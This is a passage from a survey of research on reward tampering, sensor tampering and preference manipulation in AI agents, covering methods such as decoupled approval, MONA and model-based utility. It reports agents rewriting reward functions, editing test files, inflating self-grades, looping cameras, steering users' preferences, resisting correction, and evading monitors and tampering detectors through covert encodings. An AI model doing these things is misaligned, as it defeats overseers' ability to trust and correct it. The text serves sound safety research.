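Schmidhuber's idea remained largely theoretical until Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built it into ordinary learning algorithms. Their method treats every new experience as something that might change the agent's values for the worse. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives a reward that differs noticeably from what its own reward model predicted.
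2. The program makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores the behaviour of both copies by the agent's present estimate of long-run reward, which stays frozen during the comparison.
4. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience. Otherwise the agent keeps it and learns from it.

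One test was a version of rocks and diamonds in which each diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and each rock earns −1. Pressing a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the filtered agent did about as well at the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers found the same pattern in three other gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each.

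The filter needs a sound initial estimate. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues got one by first training the agents in versions without the means of cheating, such as the switch. They also prove that if the estimate is always within ε of the true return, the filter never accepts an experience that makes the resulting policy more than 2ε worse.

In this test the original reward function is correct and the later one is wrong. In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld the reverse is true, so the filter would probably do harm. After the user's correction, a copy of the agent that learned to gather diamonds would score badly under the old reward function, so the agent would discard what the copy had learned. Comparing new values with old ones separates corruption from correction only if somebody has already made sure that the old values are right.

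### Treating the reward function as a fact to discover

An agent could welcome corrections if it regarded them as evidence. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the reward depends on the intended reward function, Θ*, which the agent never sees. The user supplies data, D, such as instructions or examples:

```
Θ* → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ ← Θ*
```

No arrow runs from the agent's actions to Θ*, so the agent cannot tamper with it. The data can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions, so the agent's only remaining incentive is to make the data more informative. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user goes straight to them to find out what to gather.

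An incentive to gather information is mostly welcome, but it might lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. A more basic problem is that the designers have to tell the agent how the data relate to Θ*, because the agent never observes Θ* and so can't learn this from experience. Designers commonly assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this doesn't describe data that the agent has corrupted. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

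Another approach is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a safe default policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence which function that is. If we tell it to maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If we tell it to maximise the one that would have been there in an hour had we never switched it on, it can still write a note, but the note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

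In the gridworld, suppose the default policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It can then gather diamonds without visiting the user. The designers no longer have to specify how data relate to the user's real wishes, but the agent has to predict correctly what would have happened under the default policy.

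It may also ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. This is a serious limitation because people often notice a mistake in their instructions only when they see how an agent follows them. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the process caused trouble, people could then replace it with one that always returns the current reward function.

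| Agent | What stays fixed | Behaviour in the gridworld | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | Rewrites both numbers, gathers everything | To tamper |
| Current rule, planning for later changes | The present reward function | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | To resist correction |
| Current rule, ignoring later changes | The present reward function and the plan based on it | Passes the user, gathers diamonds | None on the reward function |
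| Direct learning | The intended reward function, which is latent | Visits the user, gathers diamonds | To obtain better information |
| Counterfactual | The function that a safe policy would have led to | Predicts the correction, gathers diamonds | To obtain better information |

### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent that learns its reward function may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, with 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

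| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, either career being equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, either career being equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

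A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it expects to learn. A child who knows that the parents disagree can pick a career by picking a parent. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter standard. Some fact about the environment, μ, must determine the reward function, or at least its probability, and the agent's history h must serve only as evidence about that fact:

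P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Parents who always agree satisfy this equation, because asking either one reveals what both think, but parents who answer independently don't. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, and a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. The environment is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the answer. The child can't shift the average result but can still influence the result in a particular case.

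Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid version of the story. The agent can reach the money or the stethoscope in one move, the father is one square away and the mother two, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The correct career is whatever the mother would say. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the ordinary agent detours to ask her, although it already knows the answer, because the banker's reward takes effect only if it asks. It earns 9.5, while an agent that uses the counterfactual method goes straight to the money and earns 9.9.

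When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent avoids asking. Without asking, its reward is an even mixture of the two careers, so it takes the money and counts this as 4.9, when the correct reward is −0.1. When the parents answer independently, it asks the father because he is nearer. It counts its average reward as 5.2, but the correct average is 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asks the mother.

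Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, so a designer who wants to avoid both problems should aim for an uninfluenceable one. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To remove the agent's influence, the designer therefore has to settle a great deal in advance, including, in this example, what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

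### People who change their minds

Uninfluenceable learning assumes there is a fact for the agent to learn. If the agent serves a person whose preferences change with experience, there may be no single such fact. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food, and the assistant cannot follow both her earlier request and her present one.

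Carroll and colleagues model this with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person can be in. The assistant's actions can move the person from one state to another. Bob, for example, would rather never see conspiracy theories, but if he saw enough of them to become a believer, he would always want more.

Suppose the assistant's reward follows Bob's preferences as they change. The assistant loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, because Bob dislikes it, but earns 100 from the new Bob for every later one. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have much the same objective, because each click is scored by the user's preferences at the time. They prove that in a broad class of simple cases, if the changed person can give a higher average reward,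 influencing them is always worthwhile for a system that plans far enough ahead.

Suppose the assistant keeps Bob's initial preferences fixed, as current-reward-function optimisation does. If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, it leaves him alone. But if he already believes them when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him and will draw him back if he drifts away. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will say he wants more. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's first opinions could likewise keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would have come to question.

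Using a person's initial preferences as the fixed standard doesn't remove an assistant's incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although this changes his preferences and he would rate every step of his new life at −10.

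They compare eight objectives in all, and each has a serious drawback.

| Whose preferences judge each step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the beginning | Can lock preferences in |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping someone change for the better |
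| The person's at that step, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's at that step, planning one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| One set chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Another option is to judge by the preferences a person would have had anyway, which corresponds to the policy baseline that Farquhar and colleagues tried on recommenders. This allows people's preferences to change after the first day, but it still fails Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry if left to himself. Planning only one step ahead removes slow manipulation but not clickbait. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain that when a system learns from likes, people read a post before deciding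 whether to like it, so the system can use the post to influence their emotions and earn the reward in a single step.

Bob's case seems to call for freezing his original preferences, but only because of the story attached to the model. The same numbers would fit a pupil who hates the first music lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a model's formal structure may not be enough to identify the right objective. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar view about people whose moral judgements shift between sessions. An AI system should follow the change if the person has thought more carefully in the meantime, but arguably not if they stopped considering some of the information. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the change came about.

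A designer who can't tell could limit the amount of influence instead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limiting both the total difference over time and the size of any single shift. Unlike a complete freeze, this allows some change. But the limits apply to the music lessons as much as to the conspiracy theories, and somebody still has to choose the baseline and set the limits.

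### Evidence from language models

Carson Denison and colleagues showed in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) that language models could move on to reward tampering after learning milder forms of cheating. According to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the researchers trained models on a curriculum of environments with increasing scope for gaming, then put them in a new environment where they could rewrite their own reward function. Some did so, although nobody had trained them to. The rate was below 1%, but neither retraining the models to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

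Language models can also learn to inflate a score they control directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models answered questions and then graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward, the reward soon rose almost to its maximum of 1, while accuracy stayed low. When the models graded themselves in response to the same prompts but the grade didn't affect the reward, they inflated their grades much less, so self-grading alone doesn't explain the result. The models could raise their reward without changing any program, because the reward rule already used the grades they gave themselves.

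Much of what researchers report as reward hacking is gaming. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted nine gridworlds from 2017 into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, spread over five random seeds. Some of the gridworlds were designed to separate the reward the agent receives from a hidden score for what the designers wanted, and in those the researchers compared the two.

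The agent can't rewrite the reward function in any of the nine games. The closest case is Tomato Watering, where the agent can tamper with the reward function's inputs by using a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on observed reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts left out the goal, so a gap like GPT-5-mini's is weak evidence that a model set out to exploit the bucket. Good scores can also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did best at accepting interruption, but it walked onto the interruption square because it mistook the square for an item to collect.

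Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the observed reward in four of the games. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps but is rewarded for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters they reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, where completing laps would have earned about 50. The untrained models showed no such gap. Encouraging exploration and giving more precise credit for each step did not help in the games where the researchers tried them. Holding the reward function fixed would not have helped either, because the models never changed it.

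An October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues assesses 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to a loss of control over AI. Three authors rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered, and whether the findings would apply to real use. They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", based on Denison and colleagues' experiment and a 2025 study of reasoning models that gamed their tasks. The main doubt was whether models would behave this way without a special curriculum or leading prompts. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of reward hacking. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

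*LEGO-RL* (2026) gives evidence from a more natural setting, the training of coding agents on software problems. The reward came from running tests on the agents' code, so the tests were part of the reward function. Before the developers added defences, agents edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases. The developers responded by withholding the tests until grading and undoing any changes to them, so every solution was graded on the original tests. This didn't stop agents from looking up the answer in the project's version history, which they did in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, because doing so didn't require changing the tests. To prevent it, the developers had to hide the history while the agents worked.

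## Feedback that the judged action cannot influence

Those developers could grade every solution on the original tests because they had kept a copy. But if an action has already misled or flattered the person judging it, nobody can restore the opinion that person would otherwise have held. Some researchers have therefore tried to collect each judgement where the judged action can't affect it.

The most direct way to keep an action from influencing its own score is to judge it before the agent takes it, as *Corrigibility Transformation* does. Even an action that would wreck the scoring system is then scored while the system still works. The paper also gives a reason not to wait for the results. If an agent has enough options, for any action there is another with the same consequences, except that it makes some particular later goal more likely. An agent that values only consequences could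 come to prefer the second action if its goal turns out slightly different from the intended one. But judging first requires someone to evaluate every step in advance, and an agent may take millions of steps in training.

### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a way to get much of this protection without the wait. Their agents learn from approval, a score for how much the overseer wants the agent to take a given action in a given situation. The score already allows for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval and doesn't add up later scores. Each step of training goes as follows:

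1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a second action from the same policy, independently of the first, and asks the overseer about that one.
3. The overseer scores the second action. The score reaches the agent after the first action has done whatever it does to the scoring system.
4. The agent changes its policy in proportion to the score, in the direction that makes the second action more likely.

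In symbols, if θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, k for the second action, s for the situation and α for the size of the step, the update is

θ_new = θ + α × score × ∇ log π(k | s).

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-action example whose numbers can be applied to the vault. Suppose the overseer's true approval is 1 for guarding the vault and 0 for looping the camera, but looping also adds 10 to the score the overseer sends.

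| Action the agent asks about | Action it takes | True approval | Score it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Guard | 1 | 1 |
| Guard | Loop | 1 | 11 |
| Loop | Guard | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | Loop | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary learner always gets feedback on the action it takes, so it sees only the first and last rows, where looping scores far higher. If a decoupled learner chooses each action half the time, all four rows are equally common. The average score is then 6 for guarding and 5 for looping, which matches the true difference in approval of 1. The difference stays at 1 however often the agent loops, because looping raises both averages equally.

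We can check this against the update. Let p be the probability of guarding, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient is then 1 − p when the agent asks about guarding and −p when it asks about looping. At p = ½, the average push on θ is

¼ × ½ × (1 + 11 − 0 − 10) = 0.25,

which is what honest scores would give. For the ordinary learner it is ½ × ½ × (1 − 10) = −2.25, a strong push towards looping. A single corrupted score can still push the decoupled learner the wrong way, but these errors cancel on average.

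The general proof has the same structure. Write δ(k) for the true approval and c for the corruption. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)].

The last factor is always zero, because a policy's probabilities add up to one, so raising some lowers others. The corruption factors out as E[c] only because the agent draws k independently of the action that causes the corruption.

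The proof assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate and that the corruption adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise only its own score, for instance by making the overseer favour similar actions. If looping added 10 only to scores for looping, an agent that loops with probability q would see an average score of 1 for guarding and 10q for looping. Training would then favour looping once the agent looped more than one time in ten. Below that rate it would still favour guarding, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a weaker guarantee might hold if such actions are rare enough.

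The independence is also easy to lose by accident. Uesato and colleagues built a second version on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's approval. During periods of training when the agent loops often, it also often asks about looping, so questions about looping tend to coincide with inflated scores. In the two-action example, this version favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in only 15% of runs, compared with no runs without decoupling. When the researchers gave more weight to the answers to rarely asked questions, that share of runs rose to 98%.

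### Scores made of movable blocks

To test such methods, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) made the feedback a physical part of a simulated 3D world in *REALab*. The distance between two blocks encodes each score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next score, while moving the other corrupts every score from then on.

Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect small apples worth 1 each, then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the score the overseer had sent. A neural network that had learned the task from rewards no agent could corrupt stood in for the overseer, and it did nothing to discourage tampering.

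| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rewards it can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The first agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable measure of accidental collisions, and decoupled approval did no worse. But most of the improvement came from training agents on approval without regard to later scores. Agents trained that way threw a block if they met one on the way to an apple, but didn't go looking for blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The effect was similar but smaller for the Q-learning agents, whose tampering fell from 26% to 12%. These are averages over just two random seeds.

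The detector had worked well on an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Rewarding a forecast

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in January 2025. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores later rewards, but the approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

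Three paths run from the agent's first action, A₁, to a reward:

```
A₁ → S₁ → R₁
A₁ → S₁ → F₁
A₁ → S₁ → S₂ → R₂
```

Here S₁ is the situation the overseer judges, R₁ the immediate reward, F₁ the forecast, and S₂ and R₂ the next situation and its reward. MONA cuts the third path, so R₂ counts only towards the action immediately before it. The designers don't have to work out what S₂ would have been under some baseline policy, as they would for a path-specific objective, because the forecast replaces everything that happens later.

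In the vault example, suppose an agent fits a switch to the camera cable on Monday and uses it to loop the footage on Tuesday. In ordinary training, the good image on Tuesday also rewards fitting the switch on Monday. Under MONA, the reward for fitting the switch depends only on the overseer's judgment of it on Monday. But if the agent can do both in a single step, the good image is the immediate reward for that step, and MONA gives no protection unless the designers drop that reward and rely on the forecast.

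### The agent that blocks the camera

Camera Dropbox, a test environment in *MONA*, is a small game about sensor tampering. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a 4×4 grid. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn about 2. The designers' score gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second, so the trick scores 0 by that measure.

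In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from data DeepMind released. In 91.5% of cases, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it behaved as intended. For the MONA agent, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath did not retrain these agents at full scale, so the calculation confirms the published result but is not an independent replication.

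The original researchers also applied MONA training to an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so. As they let agents plan over more steps, the agents first became better at the task and then began to block the camera. In a version where blocking took two or three boxes, agents could plan over more steps before they began to do this.

However, the overseer in this game was close to ideal. The researchers computed its forecasts from a policy that already solved the task as intended, sometimes adding random errors. The test therefore shows that MONA works when the overseer's forecasts assume good behaviour afterwards, but it doesn't show how to obtain such forecasts.

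Two other experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave both training methods the same feedback, so only the assignment of credit differed. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that earned reward for passing them. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then writing a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across the problems, the MONA agent earned less observed reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

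In the other test, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored more and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe similar finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

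### What it costs to ignore results

Both methods need an overseer who can recognise a good action before seeing its results. Decoupled approval makes this harder, because the overseer has to imagine the results of actions that the agent may never take. Few people could say whether a small movement of a robot's joint is good, so Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger choices, such as where the robot should go.

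The requirement is weaker than it may sound, because the overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating. In *MONA*'s example, an agent that sends out malicious code to make money has to get past a program that scans outgoing files. Ordinary training would reward the agent for compressing the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the overseer need not suspect anything, as long as they see no reason to prefer compressed code. Some mistakes are also easy to correct. An overseer who approves a click on the wrong link will see the wrong page before judging the next click.

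The agent can also match or outperform its overseer. Suppose the forecast is the reward that an expert would collect if they took over after the agent's action. The agent can always choose what the expert would have chosen, so picking the action with the highest total of immediate and forecast reward earns at least as much as the expert would, and more wherever the expert's first choice was not the best one.

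But someone has to produce the forecast, and Heath's experiments suggest this may be difficult. Heath replaced the ideal forecasts in Camera Dropbox with those of two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent with so little skill at pushing boxes has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe.

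The biggest drawback is that a surprising success earns no credit. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer who forecast its value beforehand would have rated it poorly. The DeepMind researchers accept that MONA would probably never learn such a move. They respond that the rules of Go determine who has won. When the reward may be wrong, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling plan with an excellent score is a real discovery or exploits a flaw in the reward. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought it better to look for reward hacking in those systems and correct it.

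Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead is a compromise, but its results are not predictable. The researchers constructed a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 and one that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

### When a better forecast is worse

One could try to reduce these drawbacks by basing approval on better information about what will happen. In the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it decide on the loan, and used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to the hint. This setup brought back the incentive from ordinary training, even though the agent no longer got credit for its own later decision.

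A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hint would bet on a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they bet that way. The actual result does not affect the market price, but the price still follows the score that the result is likely to get. Cutting the path from results to approval is therefore not enough, because approval also depends on what is being forecast. In the vault, looping the camera will win approval from an overseer who forecasts the morning image, but not from one who forecasts whether the diamond will still be there.

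### The judge can change, and a plan can mislead

An action that gets no credit for later approval can still change the person who gives that approval. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant whose user becomes dependent on addictive games and is then easier to please. Under MONA, the assistant isn't rewarded for the user's later ratings, so they give it no reason to introduce the games. But it may still introduce them because the user asked for something to play. From then on, the user's approval will reward whatever suits their changed preferences. Decoupled approval doesn't solve this either, because the same user answers every query and the change biases the answers.

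An agent can also take a step that looks harmless and happens to make a trick possible. The approval-trained agents in REALab did something similar when a block lay on their route. The DeepMind researchers could not prove that MONA rules this out, but they consider stumbling on such opportunities much less dangerous than training that searches for them. MONA removes only the incentive that its own stage of training would have added, so a model may still have longer-term aims from other parts of its training.

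The agent can still influence the forecast, since the path from A₁ to F₁ remains, so it can gain by proposing actions that sound better than they are. Asking it to explain its proposals may help the overseer judge them, but also gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer. The DeepMind researchers propose making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and improving the overseer's judgement by means such as help from AI systems.

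Liang and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in 2025, also to deal with answers that merely please. In their proposal, the overseer rates an AI system's answer after seeing a simulation of what happens next. *MONA* objects that this rewards agents for arranging results that look good, as in the loan test. Both kinds of feedback can fail in the vault example. If the agent proposes to "service the camera" but intends to loop its footage, an overseer may approve the plan in good faith, and the next morning's image will seem to confirm that judgment.

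## Sensor tampering and goals about hidden facts

A looped camera feed can fool a reward program as easily as it can fool an overseer who waits for the morning image, even if nobody can change the program. Designers have therefore tried to base the reward on the diamond itself, although neither they nor the program can observe it directly.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an extreme form of sensor tampering. A "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program, d. The environment produces an observation, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives the result. At first d passes observations through unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any program, including one that ignores the environment.

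Ring and Orseau compared four idealised learners that differ only in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which arrives with its observations | Gives itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeker | Early success at a goal defined by its observations | Writes the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Writes a predictable sequence |
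| Knowledge-seeker | Information about its environment | Avoids constant use, since its own inventions teach it little |

For the reinforcement learner, let p be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, because a real box can deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box when p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values. Guarding the vault earns 0.9 on average, so the threshold is about 0.91, and an agent that can try the box out will soon be more certain than that.

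The reinforcement learner needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately. This matters in a second version of the model, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it already has the highest reward and can lose it only if a change to its code stops it from operating the box.

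Ring and Orseau point out that Schmidhuber's agent, which judges possible futures by its present reward function, would also use the box. In the vault, the present reward function gives 1 for an image with a diamond, so a future with a looped camera is rated the best available.

### Rewarding a belief or a history

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with a reward function's inputs when it pushes the relation between those inputs and the facts that matter for the task outside the range the designers intended. They don't count every change to the inputs as tampering because ordinary actions change them too, such as when a robot turns its head and its view changes. The relation has to involve the facts that matter for the task because a camera meant to show whether there is a diamond still shows whatever is in front of it after someone tapes a photograph there, but it no longer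 shows whether there is a diamond.

They built this into a version of rocks and diamonds in which the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to one of the four squares in view, and the fake stays in the same position in the view as the agent moves. The highest-scoring plan is to fill the view with fakes and walk to the goal area. The fakes also hide real rocks and diamonds from the agent, which gives it some reason not to add fakes. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera, as in the vault, where the agent loses nothing by looping the footage.

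Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should evaluate its model of the world instead of its observations. He had noticed that he cared about his dogs while they were out of sight in the kitchen, and that watching a film did not change his beliefs about them. His agent first learns a model from its history, h, which includes both its observations and its own actions. It then averages utility over the hidden states, z, that might lie behind that history:

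u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z).

In the vault, z is whether the diamond is there. An agent that has looped the camera knows it did so, and a good image leaves its probability that the diamond is there at 0.6. Doing nothing and looping the camera each have an expected utility of 0.6, while guarding has 0.9, so the agent guards. This works only because the history includes the agent's actions. A utility function that received only images could not discount the ones the agent had faked.

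Hibbard tests the idea on two small worlds. In the first, three hidden on-off variables run through a repeating cycle, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of them and earns utility for matching the third. Hibbard proves that it will leave the delusion box off, because the box would hide the slips and make its estimates worse. In the second, a variable keeps its value for four steps before a random draw resets it, and the agent has to predict the next value. It is right 87.5% of the time with the box off, but would be right only half the time with the box always on.

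In both worlds the agent avoids tampering with its sensors because it needs them. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a fully predictable world once the agent has learned how the world works. The agent also lacks this reason in the vault, where guarding and looping together score 0.9, the same as guarding alone.

Hibbard's designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description then has to match something in that model. If the goal is John Smith's health, the description might include his name, address and photographs. That description could match nothing in the model, or several things. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

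Everitt and colleagues analyse a general version, the belief-based reward. The reward function receives the agent's belief state, the internal summary of its history that it uses for prediction. Faking an observation gains the agent no reward if its beliefs allow for the fake. But the agent might gain by changing how it forms beliefs. One predictive model could store 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that reads the first number would treat the second model's confidence as 10%. An agent that takes such changes into account when it plans may have an instrumental control incentive to preserve its predictive model, even if that means resisting further training. An agent that ignores them when it plans has no incentive to influence the model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's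 actions.

Belief-based rewards require the designer to supply a reward function that interprets belief states correctly, as well as observations that sometimes reveal the facts. The gridworld provides such observations because the agent's view starts out clean, and trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes. Training a model to predict later views therefore encourages it to keep track of the real diamonds.

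A history-based reward uses the whole record of actions and observations directly. If the designer knows a fixed policy that reliably does the task, the reward function can reward the agent only when the record shows it followed that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward one step up, one step right and then stopping, so using the fakes would get no reward. But a designer who knows such a policy could simply program it. A useful reward function would also have to reward success by routes the designer had not thought of, and success is much harder to identify when the agent can influence the observations.

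### Goals about the causes of readings

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article about directing AI systems towards results in the world, uses the example of an agent that should put an apricot on a plate. The agent has a video feed, and a person presses a reward button on seeing an apricot. The agent could make a cheap fake apricot, press the button itself or change the signal that the button sends. The article turns this into a toy problem:

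- Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate.
- The agent receives a complicated percept, S, like a video image, and a simple reward signal, R.
- During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that only the first few hidden variables ever change. While the others stay at 0, R equals E₁.
- Later the agent gets a wider range of actions. Some of them change the other variables and produce reward without an apricot, more easily than making a real one.

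Standard training would probably produce an agent that supplies apricots at first and then switches to the easier method. A solution has to make the agent use its new abilities to get more apricots. The solution can't rely on any part of S always staying accurate, because a capable agent could put a television screen in front of any sensor.

Arbital suggests treating the apricot as a hidden cause of the readings. The designers would first need a way to identify E₁ while the agent is passive and the signals are clean, and then a training method that keeps the agent pursuing E₁ once it can break the connection between E₁ and the signals. Arbital doesn't provide an algorithm for either step.

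Its more practical alternative is to add a warning signal that marks fake successes, widen the agent's range of action several times, then switch the signal off and see whether the agent still avoids new fakes. In a remark on the page, Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that this might only teach the agent not to interfere with its own signals. He would be more hopeful that an agent aimed at the cause would keep producing apricots if somebody else interfered with the reward button. The same concern applies to an objective that only removes the agent's credit for looping the camera, because the agent may still learn from false images if a prankster loops it.

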